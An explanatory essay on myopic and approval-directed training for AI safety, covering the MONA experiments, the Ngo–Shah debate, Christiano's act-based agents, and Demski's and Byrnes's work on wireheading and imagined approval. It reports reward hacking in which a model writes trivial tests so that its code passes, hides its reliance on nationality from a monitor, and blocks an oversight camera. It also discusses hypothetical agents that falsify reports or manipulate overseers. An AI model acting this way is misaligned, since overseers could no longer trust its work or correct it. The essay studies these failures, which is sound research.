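In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward depended on the share of these tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length. This resembles people relying on an AI system to help define how they will measure its work. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training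 to improve it.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was cheating systematically. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, and the program passed them all. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on thorough held-out tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and confirmed that the MONA model had also tried the cheating strategies during training. Training did not reinforce those strategies, because the model got no extra reward for writing easy tests.

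The second setting was a simulated loan office. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it in 70% of cases. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

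0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Over five seeds, the ordinarily trained model scored higher than this while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which shows that nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the change. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, so the penalty probably wasn't what taught the model to conceal the information.

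The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world on a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and a penalty of 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to deliver one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera always increases the total reward if it works.

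This world is small enough that researchers can calculate the best policy for any planning horizon. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent delivered one box and stopped, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera. Adding random noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, the agent did the job without hacking at some intermediate horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn anything useful.

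In the grid, the researchers also trained a small neural network that began by blocking the camera every time. MONA training made it stop, and it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a network that started from scratch. This result helps to answer the possible objection that MONA avoids hacking only because its agents never come across the hack.

These results are good evidence that giving early steps credit for later rewards can cause multi-step hacking, and that removing this credit can prevent it. They are weaker evidence about how MONA would work in practice, because the language models took only two steps per task and the researchers had designed the tasks to make hacking profitable and easy to detect. In a fourth setting, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but neither it nor MONA did,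 so the comparison was inconclusive. When a reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks that nobody had selected for hacking, Farquhar and colleagues replied that they had tried more realistic settings early on, but had found it too difficult to get any kind of multi-step training to work on language models. They said the core team had since moved on to other projects.

### Where the approval comes from

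An overseer who sees an action's results can often rate it more accurately than one who has to predict them. Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results in the loan office. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen copy that was no longer learning made the loan decision, and the model received the score for that decision as approval for its summary. Training was still myopic, and the model had no future self to cooperate with, but it quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to decide based on nationality.

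The agent's reward for the summary now included a later result, so the summary could be the first step of a hack that someone else completed. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences in the world. They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The water company could apply them to a proposal to install new pumps.

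1. **The overseer's own plan.** Hugh imagines how he would finish the job himself and approves the pumps if they would help him do it. This is very safe but very restrictive, because he must be able to plan the whole job.
2. **The overseer's prediction.** Hugh judges how useful the pumps would be if the agent carried on from there, without seeing what it does next. He only has to recognise a good step. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.
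3. **A stronger predictor.** Hugh asks a research team or sets up a prediction market. This allows for plans that he could not assess alone, but the forecasters may correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it would come from cheating.
4. **A trial by the overseer.** Hugh finishes the job himself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases his approval on the result. The agent cannot rely on hacks that Hugh would never carry out, but it can set one up and nudge him into completing it. The frozen copy in the loan office played Hugh's part.
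5. **A trial by the agent.** The agent finishes the job in a simulator. If the simulator were perfect, its incentives would be much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning. A real simulator leaves things out, and the agent at least has no incentive to exploit those.
6. **The actual result.** Hugh waits until the job is over and calculates the approval from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

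The important change is from predicting whether the agent will succeed to predicting whether people would be happy with how it succeeded. A prediction market can forecast the company's leak statistics very well and still be useless for the second kind of prediction if the traders expect the agent to falsify those statistics.

An overseer can still see some of an action's results. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent that books a restaurant table on a website. They would let the overseer see the page that appears right after each click, because this seems safe and prevents many silly mistakes. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the agent can go back at the next step.

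### Can a machine supply the approval?

In the grid world, the approval came from an exact calculation of the right behaviour. A practical system would need something like a trained model of Hugh. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact calculation with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

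For comparison, Heath used the data that the original researchers had released. In that data, the ordinarily trained neural network hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as its designers intended in 7.7%. With exact approval, MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. The best of Heath's agents with learned approval also never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

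We can learn little about safety from this, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges this and attributes the failures mainly to too little training. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. Longer training might make such agents competent or teach them to hack.

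Heath's design also loses one of MONA's advantages. Its classifiers learn from examples labelled as hacks, so somebody must already know what the hack looks like. In the original experiments, MONA worked without anyone telling the overseer what to look for.

### How large should a step be?

Myopia offers no protection within a step. If the water agent's step is "manage the network this year", it can carry out a whole multi-step hack before Hugh next rates it, whereas a step of one valve setting limits the damage it can do between ratings. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable harm.

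Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website, but these units may be too small to be practical. For an agent that uses a computer, Farquhar and colleagues suggested combining perhaps 100 clicks into one step. A task of 2,000 clicks would then need 20 ratings, and each rating would have to cover everything a person could do in 100 clicks. Nobody knows how short a step would have to be to be safe for a system far more capable than people, but it might be very short.

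Designers can also keep the step small but let the agent look a fixed number of steps ahead, and rely on approval for anything later. In the grid world, a longer horizon usually brought better performance and more hacking. In versions where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. But a designer who doesn't know the hack in advance can't use this to set the horizon, and has to guess cautiously.

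A longer horizon does not always lead to a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead takes the best path by luck and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes another path and earns −91. A myopic agent could likewise begin a long hack by chance, because the first part looked good at the time. For this reason, the researchers could not prove that myopia rules out any particular class of hacks. They considered such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. This seems reasonable, since hacks that fool people for a long time are presumably rare among strategies that look sensible at each step.

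MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. A chatbot that learns from ratings of individual replies is already myopic, and it can still learn to tell people what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that simply listed the expected answer to each test. This single-step hack brought no advantage only because it made the program long and the reward penalised length. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to notice than multi-step ones, and that keeping each step small limits the harm they can do. MONA still needs to be combined with another method that helps people judge single actions.

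The MONA paper intended the method for a later time, when developers can no longer reliably catch reward hacking and training a system against a monitor teaches it to get past the monitor. The paper compared such training to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria that resist it. It did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still catch and correct most reward hacking.

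### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on decoupled approval, questioned the whole approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended the approach in the comments.

Ngo objected on practical grounds that myopic training discards information. Suppose an agent sends an email and its supervisor can't tell whether that was a good idea. With ordinary training, the supervisor can give the email zero reward and wait. If a helpful reply arrives, the supervisor rewards that, and the training algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email. With myopic training, the supervisor has to choose the email's reward immediately, so they need to understand in advance how each useful action will help.

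Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a century to reward an action. He would rather have people make those predictions than trust the agent to make them, and he would give those people AI assistants so that they are more capable than the agent they supervise.

Ngo also considered a compromise he called "semi-myopia", in which the supervisor watches the whole episode and then rates each action separately. He agreed that this would recover much of the lost information, but it would also make manipulation easier again. If ten actions in a row mislead the supervisor about the outcome, all ten get good ratings. The loan experiment with the frozen copy later supported this point, since approval based on results brought the hacking back even though training was myopic.

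His more theoretical argument was that myopic training has no special power to prevent dangerous plans. Let M(s, a) be any approval function. Define a reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

An ordinary agent that maximises the discounted sum of R will then prefer the same actions that a myopic agent prefers under M. For example, suppose γ is 1, Hugh gives an action 0.6, and the best action in the next state gets 0.8. The converted reward for the first action is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The ordinary agent can expect at most 0.8 from the next state onwards, so it values the first action at −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, the same as Hugh's rating. If the myopic agent is safe, the ordinary one is too, and if long-term planning helps one of them, it helps the other.

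This is correct, and it does not conflict with the MONA experiments. Farquhar and colleagues changed how training used the rewards but kept the rewards the same, so the behaviour changed. Ngo also adjusted the rewards, which kept the behaviour the same. His conversion shows that the protection must come partly from the approval function, but not that approval is as dangerous as the rewards people normally write down. One commenter pointed out that random ratings from Hugh could also be converted into a reward, and nobody would expect the resulting agent to seize power. Judging the danger therefore requires looking at how people arrive at their ratings.

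Shah's main defence was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably will not. His example was a well-known experiment in which a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person who rated each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah himself objected that a person who gave rewards by hand would not have rewarded the circling either. He largely accepted this objection but thought that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

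Shah and Ngo disagreed more directly about an agent that gathers berries. Ngo argued that if the supervisor approves of actions that lead to more berries, the supervisor will approve of acquiring land, money and influence, since these lead to more berries. Shah expected the supervisor to object on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo also argued that a supervisor who notices an agent gaining power without permission could penalise it just as well through the reward. By the end, Shah thought the main question was whether people can judge an action except by estimating its consequences. If they cannot, approval is a reward function based on the supervisor's guesses about those consequences.

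Shah's argument is stronger when a supervisor can recognise the bad action as it happens, as with the boat. Ngo's is stronger when every step of a plan looks like a sound business decision. In that case, the supervisor who approves each land purchase and the one who rewards the harvest may both fail to notice anything wrong.

### Tampering and manipulation

Ngo accepted that an ordinary learner has much more reason than a myopic one to seek out any steps where it can increase its own feedback, but he doubted that this would matter much. With basic security, an agent is very unlikely to discover through random exploration how to alter its own training code. An agent that does alter the code will probably have understood what it was doing and wanted to do it, so that goal must have come from something other than chance discovery.

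He took manipulation of people more seriously, since an agent can discover it gradually, but he argued that a useful myopic agent would have the same problem. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel, gets a rating after each paragraph, and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph properly, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A sufficiently accurate prediction will include the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor to give the first paragraph a better rating.

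Ngo argued that a supervisor who predicts the book too vaguely for the propaganda to work could not judge other detailed plans either. To train an agent that builds rockets, for example, the supervisor has to understand why the agent is making a particular bolt months before the bolt is needed. Ngo thought that engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so predictions detailed enough for building rockets would probably be detailed enough to reproduce the manipulation.

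This argument seems too pessimistic. A supervisor can predict that a chapter will contain propaganda without finding it convincing. People can also rely on a general understanding of why rockets need bolts. But the argument shows that a supervisor who works out the agent's future output in full detail is less isolated from it than the word "myopic" suggests.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the argument does not apply to agents that learn by imitation. Their supervisor writes a paragraph without looking at the agent's, and training rewards the agent for writing something similar. Since the supervisor never evaluates the agent's plan, propaganda in that plan cannot influence anyone. Ngo agreed, but he did not expect imitation to keep up with other methods.

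### A short-sighted signal and a far-sighted model

Ngo and Shah did agree that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically. Language models learn by predicting the next small piece of text, yet they can write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a model that predicts Hugh's view of a new reservoir has to understand the reservoir's effects over several decades, because Hugh cares about them. The knowledge and reasoning that produce a high score may extend well beyond the single step being scored.

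The danger is that a model might acquire long-term goals of its own. Far-sighted reasoning is not dangerous in itself, and Hugh would want some of it. In a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term aims makes such goals more likely. He includes training with short episodes if it is meant to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's approval term has this kind of purpose, although it rewards only plans that the overseer finds sensible.

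Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern and credit it largely to discussions such as Ngo's. A model might reason about its own situation and use its current step to commit its later selves to a course that serves its goals. A commenter compared this to economic models in which each generation looks after only itself but may still try to constrain the next. MONA's training does not reward a model for constraining its later selves, but a model that performs well for other reasons might also do it.

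Theorem 3.1 cannot rule this out, because it describes what the training objective rewards, not what goals the trained model has. The network in the grid world stopped blocking the camera because blocking it scored worse than the alternative at individual steps. If a model had a long-term goal but still chose the highest-rated action at every step, it would lose no reward by having the goal, so myopic training would not select against the goal.

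## Who does the planning inside the agent

Christiano's agent, Arthur, has to do some planning, even though it has no long-term goal of its own and does whatever Hugh, who thinks ahead, would rate highest. Predicting what a careful engineer would conclude after hours of thought is hard work, and Arthur has to organise that work somehow. Arbital's copy of the 2014 post ends with Christiano's main worries, including whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. He thought this was probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

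### Hugh's plans and Arthur's

Suppose Arthur has to decide in May whether to order a new pump. Hugh plans to connect a housing estate in October, and pumps take four months to arrive, so he would rate the order highly. Arthur needs to know about Hugh's plan, but doesn't have to want the estate connected.

To work out what Hugh would say, Arthur has to plan its own thinking. It could look up delivery times, simulate the flow of water in October, or study Hugh's past purchases. It can't do all of this by the end of the day, so it picks the steps that should improve its prediction most. This is already planning towards a goal, although the goal is only an accurate prediction.

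Arthur might also plan how to get a good rating. For example, it could hide a cheaper quote from Hugh, or get him used to large purchases so that he approves more of them next year. An agent that planned like this would have much the same reasons to manipulate people as the leak-minimising agent.

Christiano's design is meant to use Hugh's plans and rule out plans to obtain ratings. Planning in order to predict is harder to handle, because Arthur can't avoid it and some ways of predicting Hugh are terrible. *Abstract approval-direction* quotes an extreme example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking apart its user's brain to learn everything in it. Christiano replied that it doesn't take a genius to see that the user would not approve. That answers the example, because taking apart a brain is an action in the world, so Arthur would have to consider its rating. It is less clear what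 governs the steps Arthur takes inside its own machine before it proposes an action.

### Still a maximiser?

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on a machine-learning wiki, IssaRice identifies two kinds of scepticism about such agents. One is that they may be goal-directed after all. Arthur still picks the option with the highest score, so if maximising utility gives a machine reasons to trick people, maximising approval might give Arthur reasons to trick Hugh. The other is that the best way to find the highest-rated action may be to create something inside the agent that pursues goals. IssaRice calls such things "daemons" and suggests that one could eventually overpower the agent around it.

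Whether taking a maximum is dangerous depends on what the program searches through and what determines the score. Finding the latest date in a spreadsheet, for example, is harmless. Arthur's outer search covers only the actions it could take now. Arthur could therefore carry out a year-long scheme to make Hugh more receptive only as a series of separate actions, each rated above its alternatives. IssaRice lists this argument among Christiano's replies, but adds that it depends on what counts as one action, and that Christiano sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action.

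This reply doesn't resolve the worry about daemons, because a rule for choosing outward actions doesn't govern how Arthur finds them. Suppose Arthur has a subprogram reduce his uncertainty about Hugh's ratings and scores it only on that. The subprogram could suggest reading the maintenance records. It would also score well if Hugh spent his days answering the same few routine questions, because his ratings would be easier to predict. If the subprogram can send messages to Hugh without treating them as actions for him to rate, it can use them to keep him on those questions.

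### Asking Hugh about the thinking too

Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule inside the agent. Under internal approval-direction, Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly, not because it will help predict Hugh. Christiano thought that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly will add up to behaviour he approves of, just as steps that maximise some quantity X add up to behaviour that maximises X.

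He thought the result might even be better than maximising Hugh's approval. Hugh will sometimes give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and an agent that maximises his ratings has a reason to look for such actions. But Hugh would not approve of the decision to look for them, so an internally approval-directed agent would not try to exploit his errors.

This protects against a deliberate search for Hugh's mistakes, but much less against finding one by accident. If Arthur innocently compares enough proposals, some will be bad ones that Hugh overrates. Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning just as he can misjudge a pump. Asking him about every step gives him more chances to notice a problem, but it also requires him to have sensible opinions about search procedures.

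The idea is also attractive because it could make Arthur cleverer than Hugh. In Christiano's example of a chess program, Hugh could rate the program's final moves, but this would limit it to moves that look good to him. He could instead rate its choices about which lines of play to explore next. If the program makes billions of such choices a second, and each is the one Hugh would favour after long thought, it may find moves he would never have considered.

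Christiano acknowledged in the 2014 post that an agent assembled from approval-directed parts differs from an approval-directed agent, because the whole may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He called this "a feature, not a bug". It is certainly useful, but it removes the assurance that Arthur takes only actions that look good to Hugh. If Hugh approves of every step of a calculation but can't follow the conclusion, his confidence in the conclusion depends on his judgment of the steps.

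It might also be harder to train the parts this way, because examples of one thing leading to another are far more plentiful than examples of a user approving of something. But Christiano thought approval-directed parts were sometimes easier to build. He had recently written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, using a simple rule that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his answer. The model could then have made the choice and requested more labels when its predictions were uncertain.

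### One standard for the action, or one for every decision

*Abstract approval-direction* proposes two ways to organise the agent's internal decisions. Under the V(a) standard, Arthur makes every internal decision so that it leads to an action a with the highest V(a). Under the Vᵢ standard, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that decision. Just as V reflects what Hugh thinks about the consequences of an action, Vᵢ reflects what is known about the consequences of an internal decision.

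The difference shows up when a decision is useful but objectionable. Say that Arthur has time for one more step before it decides about the pump, and that these are the expected values:

| Internal decision | Expected V(a) of the resulting action | Vᵢ of the decision itself |
|---|---|---|
| Read the maintenance log | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Simulate the flow in October | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Read Hugh's private email | 0.90 | 0.05 |

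Arthur reads the email, which describes exactly what Hugh wants, under the V(a) standard, but runs the simulation under the Vᵢ standard. Christiano suggested repairing the V(a) standard by enlarging a to include everything the system does that might plausibly affect the outside world, or even every internal decision. Hugh then rates "read my email and order the pump" as a whole, so Arthur no longer has reason to read the email.

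Christiano preferred the Vᵢ standard as far as designers could implement it, but it is hard to say how far that is. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, estimates how each internal connection affects the error in the network's output and adjusts the connection to reduce that error. Christiano pointed out that this can be read as a set of simple heuristics for getting from V to the many functions Vᵢ. On that reading, nearly any trained system meets the Vᵢ standard. If the heuristics are too crude, however, the system may be following the V(a) standard instead. Hugh has no opinion about a single connection in a network, so the two standards are hard to tell apart for the smallest parts of such a system.

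Christiano argued that even the V(a) standard would be acceptable. A sceptic could object that it gives the agent exactly the same internal organisation as a goal-directed agent, which raises all the old questions about what it means to pursue a goal rationally. Christiano replied that mistakes about those questions would do little harm here, because if bad reasoning leads to a bad proposal, the proposal gets a low score. To cause irreversible trouble, an error would have to do so while the agent was choosing a single action, which he found implausible in most cases.

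Christiano offered one exception, which was extortion inside the machine. Somebody might run many copies of the part of the AI that manages its memory and reward them for forgetting a certain fact. The real part could then "decide" to forget the fact, much as a predictor might act as if it were one of many simulated copies. Christiano didn't take extortion very seriously as a threat to the agent's outward behaviour, and he took this internal version even less seriously.

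His reply is strongest when choosing an action is quick and affects nothing outside the machine. A system that reasons for hours, and can search the web or run programs while it does so, has many more chances to do something irreversible before it answers. Designers would then have to treat each search and each program run as a separate action.

The V(a) standard may also be hard to use, because the best-performing algorithms may be difficult to analyse in these terms. Christiano accepted that this was a serious obstacle to proving anything about such a system. He doubted that a better theory of rational agency would remove it, and thought it a "long shot" that such a theory would suggest algorithms that were both effective and easy to analyse.

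### Where the approval stops

If Arthur needs Hugh's approval for every internal decision, Arthur seems unable to start. To work out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of a processor to another, Arthur has to move some numbers, and it would need approval for those moves too.

Christiano agreed that approval-direction makes no sense at this level, but said the same of goals. A chess program moves a number because that is the next instruction in its code, not because it believes this will help it win, though the programmer may have written the instruction for that reason.

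The same holds one level up, for simple heuristics. Arthur might always check the pressure readings first. Somebody chose this habit, or training produced it, because it tends to lead to actions that Hugh approves of, but Arthur can follow it without thinking about Hugh. Christiano expected approval-directed and goal-directed systems to use the same heuristics in many cases, perhaps most, because a programmer often decides what a function should do next by asking what the end result should be. He thought the two approaches differed in how designers think about the whole system and which of its properties they try to preserve as they change it.

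This ends the regress, but Arthur's behaviour ultimately depends on whatever process selected its heuristics, so that process has to favour the right ones.

In 2014 Christiano thought that some selection processes, such as black-box search, probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. A black-box search tries out many possible agents, measures how intelligently each behaves, and keeps the best without anyone understanding how they work. It would have too little data about approval. It would also give designers no control over the inside of the agent, which would probably end up pursuing, as its goal, a high score on whatever test of "approval-directedness" guided the search. And an agent that maximised approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere, just as people do not reliably maximise reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it.

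He added that the shortage of data and unreliable tests would be problems for anyone who used this method to build a goal-directed agent with agreeable goals. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a whole agent this way, but he expected people to use similar searches for components.

Christiano later changed his mind. He added a note to the post saying that powerful black-box search, or stochastic gradient descent, could probably produce approval-directed agents. (Stochastic gradient descent trains a neural network through many small adjustments.) His priority had become either to make this work or to understand exactly what stood in the way. The change matters because developers now use gradient descent to build the most capable systems. But he had only changed his expectation, and he didn't explain in the note how to control what such a search produces inside the agent. A network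 can score well on approval for reasons that nobody chose, so a model trained on a short-sighted signal may still plan for the long term.

### Which Hugh does the judging?

Designers can decide where Hugh's judgment enters Arthur's reasoning, even if nobody can say exactly what happens inside Arthur. Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value II* uses this choice to distinguish two problems. Both are named after "wireheading", which means getting a reward by interfering with whatever produces it.

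The easy problem arises when an agent tries to maximize a score computed by a program, for example from the water company's leakage. If the agent judges plans by predicting the program's future output, it will find that editing the program works better than repairing pipes. The remedy is to score the predicted results of each plan with the program as it is now. The current program gives a low score to a plan to edit it, because the pipes would still leak even though the edited program would report a high score. Demski calls agents that judge plans this way observation-utility agents.

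The hard problem appears when the score has to express how much a person likes the plan. Any definition of "what Hugh likes" will probably refer to things the agent can influence, including Hugh himself. Demski saw approval-directed agents as a second use of the same trick, with the person in place of the program.

Suppose Arthur is comparing two plans for the coming year. It could replace the oldest mains, or it could send Hugh falsified monthly reports that make the network look perfect. If Arthur predicts Hugh's verdict in December, the mains might get 0.75, because the roadworks will have annoyed him, and the false reports 0.95, because he will believe them. An agent that maximises his future verdict falsifies the reports. If Arthur instead estimates how Hugh would rate each plan today, with the plan in front of him, the mains might get 0.7 and the false reports 0.02. Arthur then replaces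 the mains, even though it predicts that Hugh would be happier in December with the false reports.

However, the present Hugh has to recognise what the plan would do. Suppose Arthur's list also includes "introduce a standard form for monthly reports", and the form happens to leave out most leaks. If Hugh overlooks this, he may give the proposal the highest rating, 0.8. Using the present Hugh's judgment removes the reward for changing his mind later, but not the reward for a proposal that misleads him while he reads it. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges this problem and adds that a powerful system might produce actions so heavily optimised that merely looking at them distorts a person's judgment. According to Christiano, some researchers considered that a deal-breaker.

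Demski's description also fits an Arthur that predicts what Hugh would say about a proposal before acting on it. It fits Christiano's 2014 design for learning from examples less well, because Hugh can enter ratings long after Arthur acts. Arthur is then partly predicting a future Hugh whom its own actions may have changed.

Demski left two problems open: how such systems could compete with systems that plan ahead, and how far anyone can trust a learned model of human judgment. His bridge-building example shows why labelled examples may not be enough to solve the second problem. People show a system many situations and label those in which somebody is building a bridge. The system may learn what a bridge is, or it may learn the category "situations that people labelled as bridge-building", which fits the examples at least as well. More examples don't help, because a counterexample to the second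 category would have to be a situation that people labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Demski tentatively suggested that people should also judge the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds that contain nobody to label them. They would need explanations of those hypotheses that a person can understand.

A learned model of Hugh could go wrong in the same way. It might learn either what Hugh values or what makes him type a high number, and in ordinary weeks at the water company it would give the same ratings either way.

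### Pride as a working example

Byrnes returned to Demski's distinction in March 2026, in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. In his example, a proud man named Alex won't trick Hugh, a friend he admires, into thinking he is honest. As in Demski's solution to the hard problem, the imagined Hugh is the part of Alex's mind that scores plans.

Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a drive he believes is innate. People enjoy being thought well of by someone they like or admire, and with enough experience they also come to enjoy imagining that person's approval. This would explain how a mind could develop an internal judge that nobody put there. He allows that other motives can outweigh pride, and adds that the real Hugh's opinions hardly matter, since Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values.

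Even if Byrnes is right about the psychology, the example of Alex does not show that an agent can do without goals. Alex plans his career and holidays like anyone else, and his pride only rules out some ways of getting what he wants. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward produces a mixture of desires, some about future outcomes and some about what sort of person to be. Alex is therefore not an example of the agent Christiano wanted, which would take all its direction from approval.

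Byrnes named two difficulties in applying the human case to a machine. First, the judge would have to be learned, because people could never inspect enough plans and may be unable to read plans expressed in terms of an AI's own model of the world. Second, a judge that knows only what Hugh knows now may not understand the most useful plans.

Christiano based his own answers to both on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), his larger scheme in which each new AI learns from a person helped by earlier ones. Byrnes rejected this entire line of work. He didn't expect any of its algorithms to work very well, and thought the resulting systems would be too weak to be much of a danger or much protection. He wanted to keep the idea of approval-direction without the training methods that came with it.

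One commenter objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so arguments that such methods can't reach great ability may also rule out things AI has already done. The result is a good reason not to underestimate language models, but it is weaker evidence about IDA unless the model acquired its ability through IDA.

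### What the commenters doubted

The strongest objection in the comments on Byrnes's post was that nothing keeps imagined approval accurate. If Alex's idea of Hugh drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes had already strengthened this objection by pointing out that people can take pride in what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, since neither can correct a mistaken idea of what they would approve of.

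He answered that he was not proposing a plan. He argued that if even a few people sometimes act on their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, or when they expect those they love to despise them for it, then brains can do this and he can study how. He compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built something that didn't look like a bird. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to build the machine.

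The same commenter suspected that people behave well partly because they are not very powerful. Engineers could get the same effect by limiting an AI's intelligence, but someone else would copy the design and remove the limit. Another commenter suggested that pride may be a stand-in for cooperation, since someone who tricks a friend makes an enemy if the friend finds out. An AI might also come to care about the approval of its copies instead of people's.

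Byrnes himself had expressed "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work in an artificial general intelligence, in a comment on an earlier post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025). He examined these concerns in a follow-up, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), partly as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent system could find lies that nobody would ever catch, and might then have no reason to be honest. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, and happily contradicts people who will think less of him for it, so his motive must be pride in being honest and correct. Byrnes concluded that motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power,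 but only in some arrangements.

Byrnes was not hopeful about the arrangement closest to Christiano's, in which an AI learns its values from the approval of a particular person, Hugh. Hugh expresses approval every time he approves, but only some of those times involve honesty. Byrnes therefore expected the AI to learn to come across well, and thought that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He reasoned that the AI would flatter people if it wanted approval now and brainwash them if it wanted approval eventually. He preferred to start from a built-in dislike of confusion, which he believed could grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it. He called this his favourite plan but said he expected it to fail.

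This criticism challenges the central point of Demski's distinction. Arthur may judge its plans by an inner Hugh today, but it may have acquired that inner Hugh by learning what earned approval in the past. If it learned that seeming honest earns approval, the inner Hugh will approve the falsified reports as long as they are convincing.

Designers also have to decide whether the inner judge should keep learning, and Byrnes found both choices unattractive. If it keeps learning from new labels, the AI will eventually enter situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer reflect what people meant by them. If it stops, the AI's understanding of the world will change until the judge's old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leaned towards continued learning, which Christiano's random consultations also provide, and noted that people face the same risk.

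## How much the overseer must understand

Arthur can do no better than the ratings of his actions allow, whether they come from the real Hugh or from a learned model. Christiano wrote in 2014 that Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable. In the Arbital post that named act-based agents, he wrote that their common fundamental drawback is having only as much foresight as their user. He thought this was also part of the reason they are robust. The agent doesn't take an action if people can't understand how it helps them, which rules out both disasters and triumphs that they couldn't understand.

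For such agents to act wisely, their users must be wise and roughly their intellectual equals. Christiano admitted that this sounds demanding but thought it might be realistic.

### Why a slower overseer might be enough

His main reason was that a peer can be slow. It seemed fine to him for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system makes in a few seconds. Random consultation makes this practical. If the water company reviews one decision each working day and an engineer needs three days to study it, three engineers can keep up indefinitely.

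Extra time helps more with some decisions than with others. A week is probably enough to check a long calculation about water pressure, but it won't turn a casual Go player into a professional.

Hugh can also use any technology he has, including other act-based agents, and he can delegate the job. People already rely on engineers at large companies to make software decisions they couldn't make themselves, and Christiano expected them to do the same here. He imagined people and machines growing more capable in parallel through close interaction. The arrangement only had to last until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today, by which time he expected all current thinking about AI to be obsolete.

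*Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes how this growth could start. A weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. The smarter agent can then oversee one that is slightly smarter still, and so on until the limit is technology rather than the overseer. The first overseer therefore needs only a small advantage over the first agent. Someone writing down a goal for a superintelligent system would have to get it right without these intermediate steps.

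### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

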